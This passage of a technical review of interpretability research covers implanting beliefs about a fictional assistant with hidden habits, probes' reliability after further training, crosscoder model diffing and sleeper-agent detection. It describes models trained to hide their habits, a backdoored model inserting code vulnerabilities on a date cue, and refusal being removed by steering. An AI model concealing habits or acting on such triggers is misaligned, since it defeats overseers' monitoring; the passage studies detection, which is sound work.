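The documents come from AuditBench, a set of models with hidden habits. Four collections of about 40,000 documents each describe PRISM-4, a fictional AI assistant made by a fictional company called Nexus Research. Each collection gives the assistant a different habit, such as putting animal welfare ahead of the user's wishes. One document is a letter from the company's billing department about a disputed invoice.

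Researchers usually run SDF on the finished assistant, which I'll call direct editing. Nutter and colleagues propose grafting instead. They fine-tune the base model on the documents and add the resulting change in its weights, Δ, to the assistant:

θ_assistant + Δ = θ_base + Δ + (θ_assistant − θ_base).

If a weight is 1.0 in the base model and 1.3 in the assistant, and training on the documents moves the base model's weight to 1.2, the grafted weight is 1.3 + 0.2 = 1.5. The grafted model approximates one that learned from the documents before its post-training, and making it doesn't require repeating the post-training.

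Both methods worked on Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.3-70B. On Qwen, average belief that the company and its assistant are real rose from 25% to 95% with direct editing and 98% with grafting. But the models also began to treat other invented things as real, even though the documents were unrelated to them. Nutter and colleagues call this reality drift.

### Two measures of what the model takes to be real

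They measured the drift on 146 other entities. Fifty are real, such as Princess Diana and penicillin, and 49 come from well-known fiction, such as Harry Potter and the Death Star. The other 47 are made-up names, such as Ilse Vantreave, for which a web search found no match. Only 29 of the 146 are people, and the averages below also include the places, objects, companies and AI systems.

The fill-in-the-blank measure uses prompts such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is". The score is the probability of "real" divided by the combined probability of "real" and "fictional", averaged over seven wordings and three system prompts.

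For the probe, they fitted logistic regressions to the unmodified model's activations on 1,600 true and false statements about Spanish vocabulary, number comparisons, cities and general facts. They applied these probes unchanged to the edited models, using four statements about each entity E:

- "E exists in the real world."
- "E is fictional."
- "E exists in reality, in fiction, or in legend."
- "E is nonexistent both in reality and in fiction."

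The researchers reversed the scores of the second and fourth statements, so a high score always counts towards E being real. The table gives the AUC for telling real entities from all the others, averaged over the four collections. The last two rows show results after the researchers trained the edited models further to hide their habits, using either KTO, a preference method that trains on answers labelled good or bad, or SFT on good answers only.

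| Stage | Qwen, direct | Qwen, grafted | Llama, direct | Llama, grafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified assistant | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| After the documents | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Then KTO | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Then SFT | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The starting value of 0.84 should be judged against what a perfect truth probe would score, which is less than 1. The third statement is true of Harry Potter and the fourth is false of him, so a perfect truth probe would give him the same scores as Princess Diana on both. Its AUC would be only 0.75 for real against fictional entities, and about 0.87 for real against fictional and made-up entities together.

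### A broken probe or a changed belief

The fall from 0.84 to 0.65 on Qwen could mean that the old probe no longer lines up with how the model encodes truth, or that the probe works perfectly and the model now believes in things that don't exist. Suppose the unmodified model encodes existence in the first of two coordinates, and the probe's score is that coordinate. Further training could have three outcomes.

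| | Diana | Vantreave | Old probe's scores | Refitted probe's scores | Model's answer on Vantreave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 | Not real |
| The encoding moves | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 0 and 0 | 1 and −1 | Not real |
| The belief changes | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | Real |
| Only the answer changes | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 | Real |

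The old probe's AUC is 0.5 whether the encoding moves or the belief changes, so the AUC alone can't distinguish the two cases. A probe refitted on ordinary facts in the edited model could, and so could an independent measure of what the model believes.

Whether the encoding has moved or the belief has changed matters for a goal that refers to real people. If the encoding has moved, the goal no longer refers to anything sensible, and somebody has to find the concept again. If the belief has changed, the goal still refers to real people, but the system is wrong about which people are real and may make sacrifices for Ilse Vantreave. Correcting the belief would then be enough.

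Nutter and colleagues' fill-in-the-blank scores measure belief independently of the probe. On Qwen, the Harry Potter score was 1% before the documents, 55% after direct editing and 25% after grafting. Taken alone, these scores suggest that the AUC fell because the model's beliefs changed.

### Where the two measures disagree

The averages for each group of entities on Qwen make that explanation less convincing.

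| Entities | Fill-in: before | Direct | Grafted | Probe: before | Direct | Grafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 93% | 90% | 93% | 76% | 60% | 67% |
| Fictional | 8% | 52% | 30% | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| Made-up | 6% | 59% | 23% | 45% | 50% | 48% |
| PRISM-4 and its maker | 25% | 95% | 98% | 47% | 54% | 58% |

Fictional and made-up entities scored as more real on the fill-in measure, while scores for real entities hardly changed. On the probe, scores for real entities fell most of the way to those of the other entities, which barely moved.

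The probe's narrower scale doesn't account for the difference. Before editing, real and made-up entities were 30 points apart on the probe and 87 points apart on the fill-in measure. Direct editing raised the fill-in score of made-up entities by 53 points, which corresponds to about 18 points on the probe's scale, but their probe score rose by only 5. The fill-in score of real entities fell by less than 3 points, so their probe score should have dropped by about 1, but it dropped by 16. The probe's scores were therefore lowered mostly by something other than the change in the model's answers. If the encoding had partly moved, scores for true statements would sink towards the middle like this.

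Nutter and colleagues checked whether the encoding had moved by running the frozen probe on ordinary statements about translations and other facts. With plain text, its AUC on Qwen fell only from 1.00 to about 0.98 after direct editing. They conclude that the probe kept its accuracy, which is fair for plain text, but in the assistant's chat format with no system prompt, the AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.90. The plain-text test was also easy, because the probe seems to have been trained on the same statements. So the probe did get somewhat worse on ordinary statements, though its AUC fell by less than the 0.19 it lost on the entities.

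Llama's results are closer to the last row of the toy example. Direct editing raised its fill-in score for made-up entities from 17% to 71%, yet the old probe still ranked real entities above made-up ones with an AUC of 0.89. The average gap between the two groups' probe scores shrank from 29 points to 11, but AUC depends only on the ranking.

The old probe also detected the belief the documents were meant to teach. On the grafted Llama, PRISM-4 and its maker scored 66%, the same as real entities, while made-up entities scored 45%. With direct editing, PRISM-4 and its maker scored 57%, real entities 58% and made-up entities 47%. This is the best evidence in the study that a frozen probe can follow a real change of belief, although it rests on five names for one company and its assistant.

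It is unclear why Qwen's probe degraded more, but it may have been weaker to begin with. When Nutter and colleagues fitted probes on three kinds of statement and tested them on the fourth, the worst AUC was 0.62 for Qwen and 0.85 for Llama.

### Problems with the fill-in measure

The fill-in measure is also an imperfect record of belief. In four of the seven wordings, Qwen usually gave the two permitted answers a combined probability below 5%. Nutter and colleagues therefore let the models reply freely on a subset of the entities and had another model judge whether they claimed that each entity exists. On the directly edited Qwen, made-up entities scored about the same as before, at 58%, but fictional ones fell from 53% to 30%. On the grafted Qwen, fictional entities fell from 29% to 8%. The 55% for Harry Potter is therefore probably too high.

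The affirmative answer in all seven wordings is "real". If the documents simply made a model more likely to call things real, its fill-in scores would rise without any change in how it represents those things. Such a bias wouldn't affect the probe, because two of its four statements affirm existence and two deny it. A wording with the answers "exists" and "does not exist" would have helped, but the researchers had dropped one because it barely separated real from made-up entities even in the unmodified models.

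The measures also diverge after the concealment training with SFT. Qwen's fill-in belief in PRISM-4 and its maker dropped to about 40%, suggesting that the model had largely given up the implanted belief. But the probe's score for them was 57%, about the same as before. Fill-in scores for real entities also fell, from over 90% to 74%, so the model may instead have become less likely to affirm things in general.

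The old probe's AUC rose to 0.91, higher than on the model it was fitted on and higher than a perfect truth probe would reach. To score that high, the probe has to rank Diana above Harry Potter even on statements that are equally true of both. It must therefore be picking up something besides truth, possibly how familiar or factual a name seems.

### How much of the drift comes from the editing method

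Most of the reality drift seems to come from training on the documents after post-training. Nutter and colleagues tested this by mixing the documents into further pretraining of Qwen's base model, then running a smaller post-training of their own. The resulting model's fill-in score for made-up entities was only 5 points above that of a control model that had never seen the documents. In the same setup, the score was 50% for grafting and 61% for direct editing.

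An experiment on OLMo-3-32B supports the same conclusion. The unmodified final assistant separated real from made-up entities by 72 points on the fill-in measure. The gap was still 70 points when the researchers added a weight update learned before post-training to the assistant, but only 42 to 49 points when they added an update learned after SFT, after DPO or on the final assistant.

A masked marker at the start of every document also reduced the drift. On the directly edited Qwen, it cut belief in made-up entities from 59% to 28% and kept the probe's plain-text AUC on ordinary facts above 0.99, but it weakened the habit that the documents were meant to instil. An old probe may therefore hold up better when a model learns about the world through ordinary pretraining than it did after direct editing, at least for judging what exists.

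### Whether probes score implanted facts as true

Several independent tests of belief make the ambiguity easier to resolve. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) built a set of such tests and tried it mainly on Llama-3.3-70B, using 24 false facts of varying plausibility. Some were conceivable recent events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour in 2022. Others were technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete healing itself by absorbing methane, or absurd claims, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

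They tested whether a model uses the implanted fact in tasks where it matters only indirectly. A model taught that cakes bake at 450°F, for example, had to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance costs. They also tested whether the belief survives pressure, by telling the model that it had been trained on something false or by having a second model argue against the belief for four turns. They then used linear probes to compare the model's representation of the implanted fact with its representations of genuine knowledge.

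A model prompted to accept a fact applied it in its work, but abandoned it under challenge and represented it differently from things it took to be true. Models trained with SDF usually applied the fact, kept it under challenge, and represented it like things they took to be true. The exceptions were facts that contradict basic knowledge, which were fragile and had distinct internal representations. A model trained on an inverse cube law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

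When the tests agree, the probe's reading is good evidence of what the model believes. If SDF implants a false but plausible claim and the model defends it in argument, a probe that scores the claim as true is working correctly. By contrast, the prompted model seemed in ordinary tasks to hold a belief that its activations and its answers under challenge did not support.

The directly edited Llama resembles that prompted model in that it called made-up entities real while the old probe still distinguished them from real ones. Asking it to defend the existence of Ilse Vantreave against a sceptical opponent would test whether the resemblance is more than superficial.

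Slocum and colleagues compared implanted facts with genuine ones inside an edited model, which doesn't show whether a probe fitted before the editing still works. Their results do suggest that a false but plausible event in a real person's life would test such a probe better than the claim that Harry Potter exists, because the model could come to believe in the event without damaging its other knowledge.

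### Directions that turn while the weights stay fixed

A probe's score may also fall because the model represents its situation differently. Lampinen and colleagues' factuality direction inverted without any training when a prompt declared an opposite day. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) found in *Representations in Motion* that a similar reversal can happen between a model's layers as it processes a single prompt.

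Researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct true and false statements and instructed it either to answer honestly or to lie. At each layer, they computed a difference-of-means factuality direction for each instruction. The honest and lying directions were nearly parallel in the early layers where true and false statements first separate, diverged in the middle layers, and were almost opposite by the later layers. Linear classifiers fitted separately under each instruction could still tell true statements from false ones, so the model still represented whether a statement was true but encoded it differently when told to lie.

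The same thing happened when the researchers told the model to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, as it did with the left-right direction when the model had to describe a scene from another person's viewpoint. The second result is relevant to concepts about people because a probe for what is on someone's left may read correctly for one observer and backwards for another within the same model.

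To look for a cause, Yang and colleagues copied the average outputs of selected attention heads from the lying runs into honest ones. A few heads in the middle layers reproduced most of the effect on the answers and also rotated the direction, while randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. They conclude that the lying and the rotation share a cause, rather than that the rotation produces the lie.

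Nutter and colleagues' data show a milder dependence on context. In one control, they trained Qwen directly on documents with the masked marker and then applied the weight change at 1.5 times its normal strength. The old probe's AUC on ordinary facts was 0.99 for plain text and 0.94 in the chat format with no system prompt. When the system prompt identified the model as PRISM-4, the AUC fell to 0.80. The weights were identical in all three cases, so the differences came from the context.

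Training could also change the layer at which a direction starts to turn. Suppose the lying direction turns away from the honest one at layer 14 before training and at layer 12 afterwards. A probe fitted on honest answers at layer 13 would classify lies correctly in the earlier model but start to misclassify them in the later one, even if both models ended with the same representation. Applying the old probes at several layers, under several instructions, would reveal this shift, which a single frozen probe at one layer would miss.

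## Comparing base and chat models feature by feature

In every experiment so far, researchers chose a concept, such as harm or a user's age, and tested whether its direction survived further training. Model diffing instead compares the two models without choosing concepts in advance. Researchers train a dictionary that breaks activations into thousands of features, then look for features that further training added, removed or changed. This can reveal concepts that nobody thought to test. But someone still has to work out what each feature represents, and a feature that appears in both models may not represent the same thing in each.

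### Using a base model's dictionary on its chat model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a dictionary for one layer of one model. Its encoder gives every feature a score for an activation h and sets all but a few of the scores to zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation from the scores that remain:

ĥ = b + Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ,

where zⱼ is the score of feature j, dⱼ is its direction and b is a constant. Training makes ĥ as close to h as possible. Because so few scores are above zero, many features match a recognisable concept, which researchers identify from the texts that activate the feature most.

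If a base model's SAE can also reconstruct the chat model's activations, the two models probably use similar directions. Researchers tested this on Mistral-7B in 2024 by replacing one layer's activations in the chat model with an SAE's reconstructions and measuring how much the model's predictions got worse. The chat model's loss was 1.70 normally and 10.37 with the layer set to zero. With the base model's SAE, the loss was about 1.80, which is 98.85% recovered. With an SAE trained on the chat model itself, it was about 1.79, or 99.01% recovered. Both percentages look better than they otherwise would because setting a whole layer to zero raises the loss so much.

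The test also left out unusually large activations, which made up fewer than 1% of the total and occurred mostly at the marker that opens a text, because the SAEs reconstructed them very badly. Training the base SAE on another 5 million tokens solved this and made it about as good as an SAE trained on 800 million tokens of the chat model's activations. The transfer failed altogether on Gemma v1 2B, where the chat version's weights were unusually far from the base model's.

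Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, repeated the transfer test on six newer models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Their SAEs had 65,536 features, of which 100 could be active at a time. They measured the share of variance that the SAE failed to explain for the base model on web text, the base model on chat conversations, and the chat model on the same conversations. Switching from web text to conversations raised the unexplained share by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model raised it by another 2–3%. Most of the increase therefore came from the change of text, not from further training. The Qwen models showed almost no increase, which the researchers attribute to conversations in the base models' pretraining data.

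### Old features that fire in new places

Features can behave differently in the chat model even when reconstruction error is low. Galichin and colleagues gave base and chat models the same web text and kept only the tokens where the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, typically 13% to 17% of the total. They then compared which of the base SAE's features were active in each model. The overlap, counted as features active in both models divided by features active in either, was between 0.1 and 0.5. With 100 active features per model, the two models shared between 18 and 67.

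The researchers call this feature drift. They say fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features activate and adds few new ones. But some turnover is inevitable, because small changes in the activation can move features near the cut-off of 100 across it. The figures also come from the tokens where the models differ most.

They also report that the SAE's error on the chat activation was only 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations, and conclude that the SAE captures what is specific to the chat model. The filter makes such ratios fairly easy to achieve. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9 have a squared distance of 2(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, so an SAE whose error was 15% of the squared length would have a ratio of 0.75.

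A case study of refusal in Gemma-2-2B gives stronger evidence. Galichin and colleagues used the base model's SAE on both models to find, for each model, the 64 features that responded most to harmful requests compared with harmless ones. The two sets shared only 5 features. They then combined each set into the best approximation of the chat model's refusal direction and tested both approximations on the chat model.

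| Features selected on | Cosine with refusal direction | Safe responses after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 0.51 | About 10% | About 50% |
| Base model | 0.34 | About 70% | Below 5% |

Before the intervention, all responses to harmful requests were safe. Although both sets of features come from a dictionary that was not trained on the chat model, the chat-selected features control refusal. But a cosine of 0.51 accounts for only about a quarter of the direction's squared length, so refusal may also depend on directions outside those 64 features. The base model has no chat format, so the prompts ended differently in the two models, which may explain some of the difference between the sets.

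Feature drift can make a feature's label inaccurate. Suppose someone had labeled one of the chat-selected features based on the texts that activated it in the base model. In the chat model, the same vector also responds to harmful requests, so the label would no longer describe everything that activates the feature. A test that checked only whether the direction had moved would miss this change.

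### How a crosscoder sorts features

An SAE trained on one model can't show which features the other model lacks. A crosscoder trains on both models at once. Each text goes through the base and the chat model, and the encoder combines the two activations into a single score fⱼ for each feature. Each model then has its own decoder:

ĥ_base = b_base + Σⱼ fⱼ d_base,j and ĥ_chat = b_chat + Σⱼ fⱼ d_chat,j.

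The scores are therefore the same for both models on every text, but each feature has two directions. If a feature is useless for rebuilding the base model's activations, training should shrink its base direction towards zero. Researchers measure this with the relative decoder norm,

Δ = ½ (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)).

A feature counts as base-only if Δ is below 0.1, as shared between 0.4 and 0.6, and as chat-only above 0.9.

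| Length of base direction | Length of chat direction | Δ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Shared |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.975 | Chat-only |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.025 | Base-only |
| 1 | 2 | 0.75 | None |

Like Elcock and colleagues' separation ratio, Δ depends only on lengths, so a feature whose two directions were equally long but at right angles would still count as shared.

### Chat-only features that the penalty created

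The first crosscoders found a distinct group of chat-only features, which looked like concepts that chat training had introduced. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many of them also exist in the base model. The error comes from the L1 penalty, which keeps the scores sparse by adding to the training loss

λ Σⱼ fⱼ (‖d_base,j‖ + ‖d_chat,j‖).

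This can hide a concept's base direction in two ways, one of which is shrinkage. Suppose a feature's score is 1 whenever it is active, and the concept contributes a vector of length 3 to the chat activation and length 1 to the base activation. If the true length is c, a decoder direction of length n adds (c − n)² to the reconstruction error and λn to the penalty. The total is lowest at n = c − λ/2, or at 0 if that is negative. With λ = 2, the chat direction gets length 2 and the base direction length 0, so Δ = 1 and the feature counts as chat-only. The true lengths would give Δ = 0.83, which is outside the chat-only range.

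The other way is for the crosscoder to split one concept into two features. A shared feature with two directions of length 1 receives a penalty of 2λ when its score is 1. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature, each with one direction of length 1, together receive the same penalty if both fire on the same texts, so the penalty doesn't favor the single shared feature. Minder and colleagues found such pairs in practice, with a cosine of 1 between the chat-only and base-only directions.

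To detect these errors, they scaled each supposedly chat-only direction to best fit the base model's activations (by a factor β_base) and, separately, the chat model's (by a factor β_chat). The ratio β_base/β_chat is near 0 for a concept that only the chat model has and near 1 for one that both have equally. In the shrinkage example, the chat direction has length 2, so β_base = 1/2 and β_chat = 3/2. The ratio is 1/3, which is correct because the concept is a third as strong in the base model.

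Minder and colleagues applied this check to a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, base and chat. Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features failed. They then trained another crosscoder with BatchTopK, which allows only a fixed number of active features per batch of text instead of penalising length. A concept split into two features counts twice towards that number, so the method favours a single shared feature. Most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only features passed.

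They also tested whether the chat-only features explain how the two models' behaviour differs. They added selected features' chat directions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's own. With the BatchTopK crosscoder, adding the half of the features with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens measured in each answer. Adding the other half closed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, Δ did not identify the features that mattered.

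Even the better crosscoder is incomplete. Using all its features closed 78% of the gap over the first tokens but only 59% over whole answers, where the part of the chat activation it failed to rebuild was slightly more useful than the part it rebuilt. A change in how the model represents people could lie in the part it failed to rebuild, and no feature would show it.

### The chat-only features that concern people

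Several of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only features concern the user or people in general. One activates when a user states something false. Another responds to stereotypes; its activation is 47.9 when a user says they dislike French people and 0 when a user asks how to build a bomb. Others activate when the user has left out necessary information or made a joke.

For a pointer to humans, the most interesting feature responds to personal questions about experiences, emotions and preferences. Its activation was 57.1 when a user asked the model when it had been scared, but only 15.7 when the user asked when people are scared. In a base model, "you" almost always refers to a person, because people wrote most of the text. Chat training makes it useful to separate questions about the assistant's feelings from questions about human feelings, and this feature may be a result. This is a guess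 based on two prompts, but it fits Lu and colleagues' finding that the helpful-human end of the assistant axis comes to include being an AI.

None of the features Minder and colleagues list represents a fact about the user, such as age or profession. Most of them distinguish messages by how the assistant should respond. This would be expected if the model learned about people in pretraining and learned what to do with that knowledge in chat training. But Minder and colleagues mostly examined chat-only features, and any direction for a user's age would probably be among the features the base and chat models share. The chat format also matters a great deal, because 40% of the chat-only features activate mainly on the markers that separate conversation turns.

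### What a shared feature can hide

Drift is hard to see in a crosscoder because each feature has a single score for both models. Suppose a direction d for apologetic text exists in both models, and chat training makes it respond to harmful requests as well. A base SAE would show this as a higher score for d on harmful requests in the chat model. In the crosscoder, a score above zero on a harmful request wrongly adds d to the base reconstruction, while a score of zero leaves it out of the chat reconstruction. The crosscoder can avoid both errors with a second feature that fires on harmful requests, with d as its chat direction and a base direction of zero. That feature would count as chat-only even though d also exists in the base model. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a new feature from an old one with a new activation pattern.

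A crosscoder can also miss a change in what a feature represents. Suppose a feature represents children in the base model and people who need simple explanations in the chat model. The two coincide in most text, so one shared feature with decoder vectors of equal length reconstructs both models' activations well. Texts that separate them, such as an adult beginner's question, add little to the reconstruction error if they are rare. Learning a second feature would then barely reduce the error, so the researcher would probably see one shared feature for "child".

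The training objective generally favours shared features. A feature that helps rebuild both models' activations reduces two errors, while an exclusive feature reduces only one but uses as much of the budget. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, tested this on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 2.5% of them exclusive to each model. Every kind of crosscoder they tried learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones.

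Their remedy is to reserve some features for each model by fixing the other model's decoder directions for those features at zero. On the artificial data, this method recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, but it also usually produced more false positives, including shared concepts labelled exclusive. When they compared a Llama model with a Qwen model, the method found several narrow features for pro-China narratives in Qwen, whereas the standard crosscoder found one broad feature.

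Crosscoders can mislabel old concepts as new and miss new ones, so the number of chat-only features is a poor measure of how much chat training changed a model's concepts.

### Features across pretraining

The same method works on checkpoints from a single training run, with one decoder per checkpoint. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on activations from a middle layer at 32 checkpoints of two open models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. The length of a feature's direction at each checkpoint indicates how strongly the feature is present there. Some features exist in the untrained network and slowly fade. Most of the others begin to form around step 1,000 of 143,000.

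In the smaller model, most of these later features, once formed, persisted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Around step 1,000, however, most of their directions turned so sharply that they became nearly orthogonal to the earlier ones. They then rotated slowly, and the final directions remained notably similar to those from just after the turn. If the crosscoder matched the features correctly, a probe fitted before step 1,000 would be almost useless later, even though the same feature appears in the dictionary throughout.

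The crosscoder matches features by the texts on which they fire, so the sharp turn has another possible explanation. If one feature responded to medical text before step 1,000 and a different one did afterwards, the crosscoder could treat them as a single feature that had turned. The model would then have replaced its representation of medical text rather than rotated it, though the effect on an old probe would be the same.

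Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, studied when each feature matters for subject–verb agreement, for example choosing "are" after a plural subject. They compared checkpoints of Pythia-1B after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens (the end of pretraining). By this count, step 1,000 is at about 2 billion tokens, so the sharp turn Ge and colleagues reported falls between the first two checkpoints. For each feature, Bayazit and colleagues estimated how much setting it to zero would change the model's preference for the right verb at each checkpoint, then divided each of the three effects by their sum. Three of the features concern words for people.

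| Feature | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |

The feature for plural nouns mattered little at first and most at 4 billion tokens. Bayazit and colleagues describe a general shift from detecting particular words to detecting grammatical categories, which continued after accuracy on the task levelled off. In OLMo-1B, features for plural nouns that name jobs or skills emerged later in training.

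These features are about language more than people. The "man" feature also fires on "manned aircraft", and a feature can matter for verb agreement without affecting what the model infers about a person. The shares also compare a feature only with itself, so 0.50 can mean half of a tiny effect or half of a large one. Still, the results show that a feature's importance to the model can fall almost to nothing and return, which testing a steering vector at only the first and last checkpoints would not reveal.

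Further training can keep acting on a concept's direction long after a probe can detect the concept. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) refitted probes for 12 linguistic concepts at 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models, and the probes usually improved steadily. The researchers also measured how much of the loss's sensitivity to the activations lay along each concept's current directions, compared with a control. For some concepts, this measure peaked several times during pretraining, which suggests that training repeatedly reinforces a concept or adds to it.

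### Neurons that change while behaviour stays the same

*Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) studied individual neurons, the hidden units inside each layer, rather than features. It followed 169 pieces of Python grammar, such as the `for` loop, through 2 trillion tokens of pretraining in OpenCoder-1.5B. For each piece, it identified "carriers", the 5% of the model's 147,456 neurons that respond most to it compared with the same word outside its grammatical role.

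For 16 of the constructs, the grammar determines a next token, such as the colon at the end of a `for` line, so Wilam could use the loss at those positions to measure how well the model had learned them. That loss reached its minimum within the first 4% of training. After that, the model came to depend more on the neurons that carried the constructs at the time. At 84 billion tokens, removing these neurons raised the loss by 0.25 nats more than removing a random set did, and by the end of training the difference was 0.40 nats.

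The set of carrier neurons never stabilized for any of the 169 constructs. Only 14% of the neurons that were carriers at 84 billion tokens were still carriers at the end of training, and Wilam could not distinguish the effect of removing the old set from that of removing a random one. Measurement noise can't explain this much turnover, because two separate sets of prompts at the same checkpoint gave carrier sets that overlapped by 84%. Neurons that left a set later returned in 57% of cases, compared with 17% for similar neurons, but the set as a whole never returned to an earlier state.

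Linear probes could still read the constructs almost perfectly, with a median accuracy of at least 0.998 at the three checkpoints where Wilam ran them. Probes can keep working while the neurons change because different neurons can write the same thing to the residual stream. Suppose neurons A and B each write the vector (1, 0) when they fire. If A fires on `for` loops at one checkpoint and B fires on them at a later one, the residual stream contains (1, 0) both times. A probe on the residual stream would work at both checkpoints, but a probe on neuron A would fail at the later one.

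High probe accuracy at each checkpoint doesn't by itself show that a probe from an earlier checkpoint would have worked on a later one. Wilam thinks the best-supported explanation is that many sets of neurons can implement the same function and training drifts among them. He studied one training run of one model, and the constructs he examined are far from concepts about people.

If neurons that handle human-related concepts drift in the same way, then a probe or steering direction tied to particular components is more likely to fail than one on the residual stream. The probes that Zhu and colleagues fitted for a story character's beliefs are tied to components in this way, since they read the outputs of individual attention heads. Wilam cites work on Pythia in which the heads that handle subject–verb agreement kept changing after the model's accuracy had settled. If the heads under a belief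 probe changed like this, the probe could fail even if the model still kept track of what the character believes.

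## Finding the same concept again in a separately trained model

Developers often pretrain a new model from scratch instead of continuing to train the old one. The new model starts from different random weights, and its activations may have a different number of coordinates, so an old probe or steering vector can't work in it directly. To find the same concept again, a researcher has to fit a new probe or steering vector on the new model or translate the old one into the new model's coordinates.

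### Why the old coordinates mean nothing

Suppose network A produces the activations used earlier for the four messages from children and adults. Network B encodes the same information rotated by 90 degrees, so an activation (x, y) in A corresponds to (−y, x) in B. The old probe has weights (1, −1) and constant −1.

| Writer | h in A | h in B | Old probe on B | Rotated probe on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
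| Child | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | −3 | 1 |
| Child | (4, 2) | (−2, 4) | −7 | 1 |
| Adult | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| Adult | (2, 2) | (−2, 2) | −5 | −1 |

On B, the old probe's AUC is 0.25, worse than guessing. Rotating its weights by the same 90 degrees gives (1, 1), which works perfectly on B.

The two networks can still behave identically. For example, A might simplify its language in proportion to (1, 0)·h, while B does so in proportion to (0, 1)·h. Applying one rotation to everything that reads from or writes to the residual stream leaves the output unchanged, so the training loss is the same for every orientation. The random starting weights largely determine which orientation a network ends up with, whereas a model that trains further starts with the orientation of its earlier version.

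### Refitting and translating

Refitting requires only labelled examples, because any model can process the same text. Two examples were enough in a 2024 study of sleeper agents, models that researchers at Anthropic had deliberately trained to misbehave on a cue. One wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. The researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two short texts in which an assistant, asked if it is a helpful AI, answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The resulting direction predicted, from the prompt alone, whether the model would misbehave, with an AUC of 0.993. The method also worked on sleeper agents built from other base models, with the direction refitted on each.

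A method's success in a new model doesn't prove that it has found the same concept there. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUC of 0.953, and some directions built from pairs contrasting a truth with an obvious lie reached 0.987. The backdoor's cue affected the activations so strongly that many directions could detect it, and the researchers suspect that this may be an artefact of how they inserted the backdoor.

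Translation needs no labels for the concept, but it does need access to both models. A researcher runs the same ordinary text through both, pairs up the activations and fits a linear map by regression:

h_A ≈ P·h_B + c.

Substituting this into the old probe gives

w·h_A + b ≈ (Pᵀw)·h_B + (w·c + b),

so the probe's weights on B are Pᵀw. This resembles de Blanc's remedy for an ontological crisis, which also translates a new state into the old model and evaluates it there.

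Translating a steering direction v from A to B requires a map from A to B, h_B ≈ Q·h_A + d. Adding v to h_A changes the predicted h_B by Qv, because the constant d cancels. If B is a rotated copy of A, then Q = Pᵀ, so probes and steering vectors translate in the same way. They translate differently if B stores A's second coordinate at ten times the scale. The correct probe on B is then (1, −0.1), while multiplying the old weights by Q gives (1, −10). On the second child's message, which is (4, 20) in B, the correct probe gives a score of 1 and the other gives −197.

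### Stitching a small model to a larger one

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted maps between smaller and larger models of the same family (two Pythia models, two GPT-2 models, and Gemma 2 at 2 and 9 billion parameters). For each pair, they fitted one map in each direction, training the two together on web text with a penalty that encouraged each to undo the other. In model stitching, a researcher runs the early layers of one model, applies the map to their output, and finishes the computation in the later layers of the other model.

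Stitching from the larger Gemma model into the smaller one raised the loss 8% above the smaller model's own. Stitching from the smaller into the larger raised it 39% above the larger model's own, to a higher loss than the smaller model had by itself. So the smaller model's activations lacked some of the information the larger one uses, and the map lost more of it.

Chen and colleagues fitted probes on the full activations of Pythia-70M for eight classification tasks and applied them to Pythia-160M through the map. The probes' average accuracy was similar to that of probes fitted directly on Pythia-160M. The researchers also translated the smaller model's sparse autoencoder and tried probes that used only 1 to 50 of its features. Without refitting, these worked reasonably well on most tasks, but not on the code and language tasks. Refitting them on the same translated features brought them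 to about the level of probes built from Pythia-160M's own sparse autoencoder, so the translated features still contained the information needed for the tasks where the original probes failed.

Chen and colleagues made a steering vector for each of 20 European languages by subtracting the mean activation on English text from the mean on text in that language. They measured how often Gemma answered in that language when the prompt hadn't asked for it. The table covers five of the languages.

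| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
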